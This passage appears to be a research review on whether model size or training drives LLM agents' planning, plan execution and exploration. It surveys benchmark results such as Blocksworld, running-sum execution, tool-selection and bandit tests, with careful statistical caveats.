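This shows that training can outweigh a very large difference in size on one well-defined job. Zhou and colleagues didn't train Maverick in the same way, so the result doesn't show that size stops mattering among models that have the training. The scoring may also have favored the trained models. An answer with one extra tool counts as a failure, even if the tool would have been useful, and the trained models could learn which tools count from over 21,000 training requests. Maverick's score also depended on the harness, ranging from 8.6% to 30.6% across four ways of organizing the search.

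The planning in this test is also rather narrow. During training, a plan earned a higher reward when its substeps, used as search queries, brought the right tools near the top of the results, so the small models were partly learning to write good queries for a keyword search. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the planner, Maverick did worse than both the trained and the untrained 8B model. They conclude that training, not scale, drives planning quality on this task. That seems fair if it isn't extended to planning in general.

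Tasks outside the training set are a better test. On a larger catalog from the same source, the trained 8B model scored 25.8%, against Maverick's best of 20.8%. It also won on two unrelated collections where each request needs only one tool, by 29.9% to 16.0% and by 69.0% to 47.9% (even the untrained 8B model beat Maverick on the second). But Maverick won by 80.6% to 72.8% on TaskBench, where the tools are unfamiliar and each request needs several. Picking a tool from a list seems to transfer well, but breaking an unfamiliar request into parts transferred less well, and the large model still had an advantage there.

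Training also shrank the differences among the small models. On TaskBench, the 1.7B and 8B models scored 5.8% and 55.3% before training and 63.1% and 72.8% after it. The gap fell from nearly 50 points to about 10, perhaps because the smallest model had struggled to follow the workflow at all. In the TravelPlanner study, training instead opened a gap that hadn't been visible before. Scores from untrained models can therefore understate or overstate how much size will matter after training.

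### How much of the difference exists before post-training

Larger models might do better after post-training only because they were better before it. Checking this requires testing base models as agents, but *APTBench* (2025) describes full agent tests of these models as infeasible and offers simpler questions instead.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets around the problem with a method called ASAP, which presents the agent's session as a document with headings for thoughts and tags around commands and results. The document opens with the first three steps of another model's attempt, and the base model continues from there. The harness runs each command and adds the output to the document. If the model repeats itself or submits an empty solution, it gets one hint.

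On SWE-bench Verified, the base version of the 9B Qwen3.5 model solved 21.9% of problems and the 35B version solved 34.2%. The 35B model also scored higher on tasks in a computer terminal (26.7% to 19.8%) and on web research (26.3% to 20.5%). Like the 30B AgentFounder model, it is a mixture of experts with 3B active parameters, so again the model with more total parameters did better without having more active ones.

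Qin and colleagues then gave four base models, including these two, the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The 9B model rose to 24.6% on SWE-bench and the 35B model to 37.5%. The gap between them was 12.4 points before fine-tuning and 12.9 after, so nearly all of the larger model's advantage in this pair was there from the start. The size of that advantage also depends on the harness. With a different harness, OpenHands, the two base models scored 33.0% and 39.2%, about 6 points apart.

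Scores differed more between generations than between sizes. The older Qwen3 model, with 30B total and 3B active parameters, solved 7.4% of the problems as a base model, 14 points below the newer 9B model. After the shared fine-tuning, it solved 19.6% and the gap shrank to 5 points. Fine-tuning may have fixed a problem with format or tool use that had hidden some of the older model's ability.

Qin and colleagues also tested a 30B model of their own at nine points during its training. Its success rate rose from 10.2% at the end of the second stage to 27.3% at the end of the third, with no change in size. By the end of the second stage, 97% of its tool calls were valid. In the third stage it began to edit and test code more often, and the share of attempts that produced a usable patch rose from 36% to 64%. That stage introduced text resembling agent sessions and also quadrupled the context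 length, so it isn't clear which change helped more.

A strong base model doesn't guarantee a strong agent either. The base versions of MiMo-V2.5 and the 35B Qwen3.5 model scored 37.7% and 34.2%, but the post-trained versions scored 74.0% and 49.4%. (Qin and colleagues used the ordinary harness for the post-trained versions, so the improvements don't come from post-training alone.)

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) finds that how well base-model scores predict SWE-bench scores after post-training depends heavily on which test the base models take. Across ten base models and their post-trained versions, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for one coding test, RepoBench, and −0.39 for another, HumanEval. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

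### What a shared recipe leaves uncontrolled

All of the agents trained at several sizes in these studies began as Qwen models, and the Qwen team may have given each size a different amount of text or a different kind of post-training. If a 27B agent beats a 4B agent after the same fine-tuning, part of its lead may come from that earlier training. The studies also don't show whether another developer's models would follow the same trend.

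The comparisons cover only two or three sizes each, and none goes beyond 35B parameters, while the largest open-weight models have over a trillion. So few sizes can show the direction of a trend but hardly its shape. On Online-Mind2Web, the Fara-1.5 agents gained 5 to 6 points per doubling of size throughout the range. On WebVoyager, the gain fell from about 5 points per doubling to less than 2, but scores there were approaching 90% and had little room to rise.

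A training recipe can also unintentionally suit one model size better than another. When Microsoft generated its training data, it stopped the model producing the examples from using complex web addresses to skip steps on a site, partly because smaller models would struggle to copy this. The restriction makes sense for building a good small agent, but it may have kept the 27B agent from learning a useful shortcut.

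Distillation is probably the hardest problem to correct for. GPT-5.4 supplied the browsing sessions for Fara-1.5, and stronger models supplied examples for the TravelPlanner, Klear-AgentForge and tool-selection studies. A small agent that copies a stronger model's way of planning may score much higher than it would if it had to work out its own.

It is unclear which way this biases the comparison. Small models may gain more from a teacher, which would narrow the gap. A large model that only imitates will also struggle to outperform its teacher, and GPT-5.4 itself scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web, not far above the 27B agent's 72.3%. But larger models may be better at copying complicated behavior, which would widen the gap.

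Reinforcement learning partly tests whether size helps with more than copying a larger model, because the model learns from its own attempts. In the TravelPlanner study, the 7B model led the 1.5B model by 13 points after both had imitated the DeepSeek model, and the gap grew to between 22 and 30 points during reinforcement learning. Size therefore seems to have helped with more than copying. In the tool-selection study, the 8B model reached 35.7% through reinforcement learning alone, without Maverick's worked examples, which was already enough to beat Maverick. However, Maverick had helped decide which answers counted as correct, so the larger model still had some influence on the result.

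## Tests of planning on problems with checkable solutions

Researchers use symbolic planning problems to test planning more directly than web browsing or trip booking tasks, which also test reading pages, recalling facts and following a format. Each symbolic problem has a short formal description that contains every relevant fact and rule, and a program can check any proposed plan.

### A small Blocksworld problem

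The best-known example is Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The state is the list of facts that are currently true, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty." Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which change the list. To pick up A, for example, the hand must be empty and A must have nothing on top.

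The shortest plan has four steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, and stack A on B. A validator program starts from the initial state and applies the steps one at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) counts a plan as valid only if every action is possible in the state where it happens and the final state meets the goal. A plan that begins by picking up A fails immediately because C is on top of it. A plan that stops with A in the hand is also invalid because it doesn't meet the goal, even if every action was possible.

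A model that plans well on blocks problems isn't necessarily a good agent, because these problems don't change partway through, as an airline customer's request can. The best setup that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested solved 78% of the solvable problems when the model wrote out a complete plan. When agents acted through tools and any illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The problems were no harder for the agents, which could have written the same plan first and then carried it out.

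### One ability that grows with size and one that may not

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into eight subtasks with open-ended answers, each with its own validator, because a single success rate doesn't show which part of planning a model does poorly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 130 questions from each subtask, 1,040 in total, to test whether all eight depend on the same ability.

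The tests covered Qwen3.5 models with 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B parameters, a newer 27B Qwen3.8 model, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B), and IBM's Granite 3.3 at 2B and 8B. In separate conditions, the models answered directly, after thinking, or inside a harness called OpenCode, where they could keep notes in files about which states they had visited and which were dead ends.

Huang and colleagues analyzed the answers with an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. Each combination of model and condition counts as one test taker. With two abilities, the chance of a correct answer is

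p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the test taker's two abilities and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties on the same scales. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. This is 50% when the two are equal, about 95% when ability is 3 units higher, and about 12% when it is 2 units lower.

Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a correct answer needs both abilities. A model that is 3 units above the difficulty on one scale and 2 below on the other succeeds about 11% of the time. Improving only the stronger ability can't raise its success rate above 12%.

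The calculation produces two unlabeled scales, which Huang and colleagues named after the subtasks that were hard on each. Operational reasoning means judging which actions are possible and what they change. Structural enumeration means working out which states are reachable and which facts, called landmarks, every successful plan must make true at some point. In the blocks problem, holding A is a landmark because no plan can put A on B without it.

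Operational reasoning rose steeply with model size, with a coefficient of +4.34 on the logarithm of parameter count, while structural enumeration barely rose (+0.07). Thinking raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. The harness raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19. The pattern looked much the same in all three families, although Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for these coefficients.

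A flat ability doesn't mean flat scores, however. The 27B Qwen3.5 model did much better than average on most of the subtasks, including those that depend on structural enumeration:

| Subtask | Example from the blocks problem | Average across models | Qwen3.5 27B with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validation | Find the first impossible step in a plan | 45.5% | 93.1% |
| Progression | List what changes when C comes off A | 46.0% | 76.2% |
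| Applicability | List every action that is possible now | 15.5% | 39.2% |
| Reachability | Name a fact that can never be true, such as A resting on itself | 29.1% | 56.9% |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that every plan must make true | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible | 2.9% | 6.9% |

The formula can explain this. A small model may fail a reachability question because it misjudges single actions. A larger model that judges them better will answer more of these questions correctly, even if it is no better at structural enumeration.

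The hardest questions are of little use for measuring the trend. Almost every model scored close to zero on action reachability, so those questions barely separate good models from bad ones, a problem Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A real improvement in structural enumeration could therefore go partly unnoticed.

The evidence for two abilities instead of one is also weaker than it looks. Adding the second ability raised accuracy in predicting held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues also rely on AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize extra complexity, and both favor two abilities. But BIC depends on the sample size, and their figures imply that they used nine, the number of models in that analysis. If they had used 27, the number of combinations of model and condition, BIC would have favored one ability. AIC doesn't depend on sample size and would still favor two.

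The follow-up experiments give more convincing evidence of what the 27B model finds difficult. The model was much better at using a list of reachable facts than at making one. Its reachability score rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when it was given a complete and correct list, but fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or missed states. Incomplete lists also lowered the score, to 36.9%.

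These results don't cover models above 27B, and Huang and colleagues say that larger models might behave differently. *PetriBench* (2026) now shows that some models can enumerate states well, although earlier results from *ACPBench Hard* gave some reason to expect the weakness to last. Those scores were below 65% for all the models tested, with a few exceptions. One *PetriBench* task is to list every reachable state of a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places by fixed rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the right list for 94.0% of easy problems, 81.8% of medium ones and 57.8% of hard ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 34.2%, 13.2% and 6.8%.

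Difficulty with structural enumeration is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. It is still unclear whether size helps to overcome it, because GPT-5.6 Sol's parameter count is undisclosed and its training surely differs from that of the Qwen models. The study by Huang and colleagues supports the narrower claim that going from about 1B to 27B parameters helps much more with judging single actions than with surveying all the states that actions can lead to.

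### A 72B model behind two smaller ones

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a Blocksworld test in which the largest model did worse than two much smaller ones. Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma2-9B each solved 40%. Mistral-7B solved none.

Each model attempted only 40 problems, and the apparent reversal comes from the 72B model solving 12 while the other solved 16. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 11 points in favor of the 72B model to 31 points against it. If two models had the same true success rate of 35%, a given one would trail the other by four or more problems about one time in five. Testers would need roughly 350 problems per model to have a good chance of detecting a real 10-point gap.

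Comparing the models problem by problem could be more sensitive, if they all attempted the same 40. The strongest evidence for a reversal that these totals allow is that the 14B model solved every problem the 72B model solved, plus four more. Even then, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result therefore doesn't establish a reversal, but it doesn't show that the 72B model is better either.

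Problem selection seems to have mattered more than model size. In another experiment in the same study, the 72B model solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems. A simple search program had solved all 40 within a fixed budget, so they were probably easier on average.

Debnath and colleagues then replaced the names of predicates and actions in those problems with meaningless tokens. This leaves the rules and the shortest plans unchanged, so a program that searches by the rules alone would do equally well. The 72B model's success rate fell to 40.0% when every name was replaced. Some of the apparent planning ability on these tests must therefore come from recognizing familiar words.

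Size did seem to help on a separate set of 40 renamed problems. The 72B model solved 35.0% and the 14B model solved none, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the smaller Gemma2-9B solved 27.5%, so the 14B model's score may reflect a weakness of that particular model, such as trouble copying unfamiliar names.

*DIRECT* (2026) found that scores on robot planning tasks did not rise steadily across Qwen3-VL models from 2B to 235B parameters.

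### Planning inside the network

A model may also plan without writing anything down. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small networks called probes to predict features of a model's answer, such as its length, from the model's internal activity before it wrote the first word. Within each of four model families, the probes' predictions were better for larger models, but this trend didn't hold across families.

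In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require two kinds of causal evidence for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write suitable words before it (backward planning). They point out that being able to predict a model's answer doesn't prove it planned, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict even though it doesn't plan.

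In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to complete. The natural ending is "an accountant," but the model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a." The 4B and 8B models did progressively better, but only the 14B model correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

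The researchers looked for a plan using transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into features that each tend to respond to one concept. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article and fed into features that make "an" more likely. Setting such features to zero made correct answers less likely, and multiplying them by five turned many wrong answers into right ones. The multiplication also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these smaller models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

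This plan extends only to the word after next. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets. The 14B model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. However, the words leading up to the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words did, so the models represented the rhyme sound in advance but mostly didn't use it to choose the earlier words in the line.

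In a few couplets, the larger models seemed to plan a short phrase such as "in the night." Planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14B, although earlier work that Hanna and Ameisen cite found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku built a whole line toward its rhyme. Choosing an article ("a" or "an") is much simpler than planning a trip, but these experiments found a planning mechanism that gets stronger with size within one model family.

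### Frontier models against specialized planners

The strongest closed models now solve far larger symbolic problems than most of these tests contain. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares them with planners, conventional programs that search for valid plans. It uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, elevator control, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

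Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings in a second version of every task, which makes no difference to the planners. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
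| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks overall than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, but their results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Scorpion Maidu did better on planetary rover tasks, solving 31 to Gemini's 16, and in Sokoban, solving 22 to Gemini's 15. Language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

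Repetition may also help explain why their plans were so long. Several valid plans had over 200 steps, while similar models failed on the swap puzzles of Guo and colleagues at around 30 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This takes many steps but very little search, so most of the difficulty is in carrying out the steps.

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. In its reasoning text, Gemini often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so familiarity with similar problems may have helped. But its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and also seven in the four it never identified, so familiarity can't account for most of its success.

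Other tests show strong performance on large block-stacking problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of its Blocksworld problems, while two planners solved 22 and 13 within a five-minute limit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro produced the shortest possible plans up to a very large problem size. Beyond that size, it began to fail outright rather than produce slightly longer plans.

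### Why newer generations don't isolate size

Parameter count is only one of the things that may have changed between GPT-3.5, which scored zero, and GPT-5, which scored 205, so the rise is weaker evidence for scale than it looks. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training the model specifically to reason. GPT-5 can also write long reasoning before it answers, and the theory of fixed-depth transformers gives a reason to expect that to help at any size.

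The Decoder reported that Meta's 405B Llama 3.1 model solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld tasks in the PlanBench benchmark, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 97.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 was larger than Llama. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently beat standard ones on both ordinary and renamed Blocksworld problems, and that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model much smaller than Llama 405B, did very well on both.

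Training can improve planning without adding any parameters. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated everyday planning problems, such as staff rosters and delivery routes, with checklists for grading the answers. Reinforcement learning on these problems also improved the models' scores on travel-planning tests they hadn't trained on. In a much narrower case, *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trained a transformer on 30 Blocksworld examples of each problem size, which had higher success rates than earlier studies had reported for much larger reasoning models.

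Model size may still have contributed to the progress between generations, but Corrêa and colleagues tested only one size from each generation, so their results can't show how much.

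## Tests of carrying out plans and of exploring

A valid plan doesn't help an agent that loses its place halfway through. An agent also can't always plan in advance, because it may first have to explore to find out what its options are worth. Researchers test carrying out plans and exploring separately, mostly with tasks so simple that even a small model can do almost any single step.

### Keeping a running total

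Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" is worth −30, the correct answers after those two words are 12 and −18. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so any mistake is one of execution.

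Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4B, 12B and 27B, all with thinking switched off. Every model except the two 4B ones was almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models still went much longer before their first mistake, and the benefit of size showed no sign of leveling off. They don't fit a scaling law, which seems wise with at most four sizes per family.

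Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with the model's nearly perfect accuracy on the first step. The error rate must have risen as the task went on.

Most of the difficulty came from combining two easy operations. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number.

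### Mistakes in the history

The error rate might rise because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added correctly, even if it started from a wrong total.

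When the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less. Three models with over 200B parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. When the history did contain errors, accuracy fell in every model tested without thinking, including those three. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and found that increasing model size doesn't eliminate it. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

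Reasoning did remove the effect in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it. The thinking models may have avoided the effect because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because they paid little attention to their earlier answers, which their reasoning text didn't mention. With thinking switched on, larger models still lasted longer than smaller ones in a test with ten words per turn instead of one.

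Reasoning doesn't fix this in every case, however. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models make similar errors after reading a failed attempt at the same problem, even when the prompt labels the attempt as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models and weaker in frontier models. A complete faulty argument probably misleads a model more than a wrong total does, because it contains more to copy. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five.

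Thinking can also help a model recover from a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but that ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

An agent's mistakes can change the world as well as the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from tests that altered a model's history but had no environment for its mistakes to affect. If an airline agent cancels the wrong booking, removing the mistake from its context leaves the booking cancelled and the agent unaware of it. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures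 resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

A later study of the same Qwen3 sizes shows that larger models don't always last longer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave them a ledger of 400 records. At each step, the model had to increase a counter, add two numbers, copy some text and flag any record it had seen before. The median first mistake came at these steps:

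| Model | Median step of the first mistake |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 147.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 173 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100.5 |

The 32B model failed earlier than the 8B model, but this is weak evidence that the larger model is worse at the task, because each median comes from only ten runs and many first mistakes were single-letter slips. The 14B and 32B models made fewer errors than the 8B model on the hardest part of the task, recognizing old records.

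Serval also added 10 to the 8B model's counter in its history. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. An agent that has to keep a count may benefit more from a harness that supplies the correct value than from a larger model.

### Execution by frontier models

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, couldn't handle more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100 with no increase in size.

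The best results in 2025 were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers haven't published these models' sizes, so the differences can't be attributed to parameter count.

Newer tests use more realistic tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with these. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 46 long tasks in a computer terminal. In July 2026, the best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven. By October, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), it solved one group of tasks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 67. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, 28% of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some repetition is useful, such as running a test again after a change, but 50% seems like a lot.

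Long chains of events are still hard for recent models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a model writes code for a 3D world in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked inside the Codex CLI harness, so part of the drop comes from the setup around the model.

### Nine models on chains of up to 16 steps

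Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared nine models on four artificial tasks. In the one closest to real agent work, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one item to find out where the next one is. It can't plan the route in advance. These are the success rates by number of steps:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
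| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B total) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Size seems to matter only at some chain lengths. At two steps, nearly all the models are perfect. At eight, the three largest open models succeed 67% to 87% of the time, while the 7B and 8B models succeed 13% and 7%. At 16 steps, the larger models lose their advantage, and the 7B model has the highest score.

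The 7B model's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is probably due to chance. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per cell, so the lead would be five successes to four.

Across all four tasks, step accuracy correlated only weakly with the logarithm of parameter count (0.36), so size would account for about 13% of the variation. With only six open models, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The interval would include zero even if all 24 combinations of model and task counted as separate observations. A straight line may also fit poorly if accuracy rises quickly up to about 70B parameters and then levels off, as the eight-step results suggest.

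Step accuracy also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but some of the fall may come from earlier mistakes that agents carried forward. Shortening the history made performance worse, whereas it helped in the running-sum task, probably because the model needs only the last total from earlier steps in that task.

Most of these models date from 2024 and the tasks are synthetic, so the study is better evidence that short tests can hide differences between models than it is of how far current agents can get.

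### Tracking changes with and without reasoning

In the file task in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. At the start, it learns which files are locked. After some of the agent's commands, a background job switches a random lock and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can work this out from its history. For example, a file that starts unlocked and changes twice is unlocked again.

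The main measure is the violation rate, the share of move and delete attempts that target a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, it was 22.8% when the model acted directly and about 2% when it reasoned before each command.

Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the test with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. Without reasoning, the agents improved gradually with size. With reasoning, they improved sharply between 1.7B and 4B. Reasoning lowered the violation rate by the following amounts:

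| Size | Reduction from reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.4 points | 10.2 to 42.8 |
| 1.7B | 15.7 points | 7.8 to 24.0 |
| 4B | 20.3 points | 15.4 to 25.3 |
| 8B | 20.5 points | 17.0 to 24.1 |
| 14B | 11.5 points | 7.8 to 15.3 |

The 0.6B figure is uncertain because that model rarely tried to move anything, and reasoning didn't help it complete the whole task. Reasoning helped the 14B agent less, probably because it broke fewer rules without reasoning and had less room to improve. In theory, a small model can make up for its limited depth by writing more, but on this task it seems to need a few billion parameters to do that well.

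Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action, because old notes go out of date. In one test with the 8B model, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but the background job then locked it. The agent still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without new reasoning and in 21 of 75 with it.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agent harnesses usually keep a failed tool call and its error message in the context so that the model can learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this can make very small models more likely to repeat the failed call. It tested six models with 135M to 1.7B parameters in a simulated office, where they called tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating events. When the options were the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the average probability of choosing the failed call rose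 from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that gave no indication of success or failure. Most of the effect remained. About 83% of it came from having the call in the context at all. Three models from the SmolLM2 family show how this changes with size:

| Model | Probability of repeating the failed call | Effect of seeing the call | Added effect of the error message |
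|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 88% | +21.7 | +2.2 |
| 360M | 75% | +16.1 | +2.5 |
| 1.7B | 48% | +11.7 | +2.2 |

The last two columns give the change in the natural log of the call's probability, so a positive number means the call became more likely. Larger models copied the call less, but they were no better at using the error message, which made a repeat slightly more likely at every size. Size predicted repetition less reliably across model families. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had a repeat probability of 30%, well below that of the much larger SmolLM2-1.7B.

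Based on a line through all six models, the problem would disappear at about 38B parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves this estimate anywhere from 20B to 79B, and Gumaan argues against using it as a prediction.

Changing the harness worked better than changing the instructions. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat itself didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the failed call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always chooses its most likely output repeats that output when given the same context.

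*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. At 1.5B, fresh, randomly sampled attempts succeeded 6.1 percentage points more often than attempts in which the model first reflected on its failed program. At 7B the two methods did equally well, although reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens. Within this range, larger models may therefore benefit more from reflecting on their failures.

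### Choosing between uncertain rewards

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit problem, where each option with an unknown average reward is an "arm," like the lever of a slot machine. A greedy agent always picks the arm with the best average so far. A better method, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to the average of any arm that the agent has rarely tried. The score for each arm is

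average reward + C × √(ln(t)/n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and C controls how much it explores. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 12 rounds and arm B has averaged 0.5 over three. With C at 0.5, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so UCB tries B again while a greedy agent stays with A.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters on bandit problems with ten arms and 50 rounds. With reasoning, the average share of arms tried rose from 40% for the 2B model to 65% for the 9B model, but was no higher for the 27B model. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

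Another failure, frequency bias, did shrink with size. Schmied and colleagues gave the models artificial histories in which one action appeared many times, whatever its reward. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time and the 27B model 14%. The 27B model tended instead to choose the best action it had already seen.

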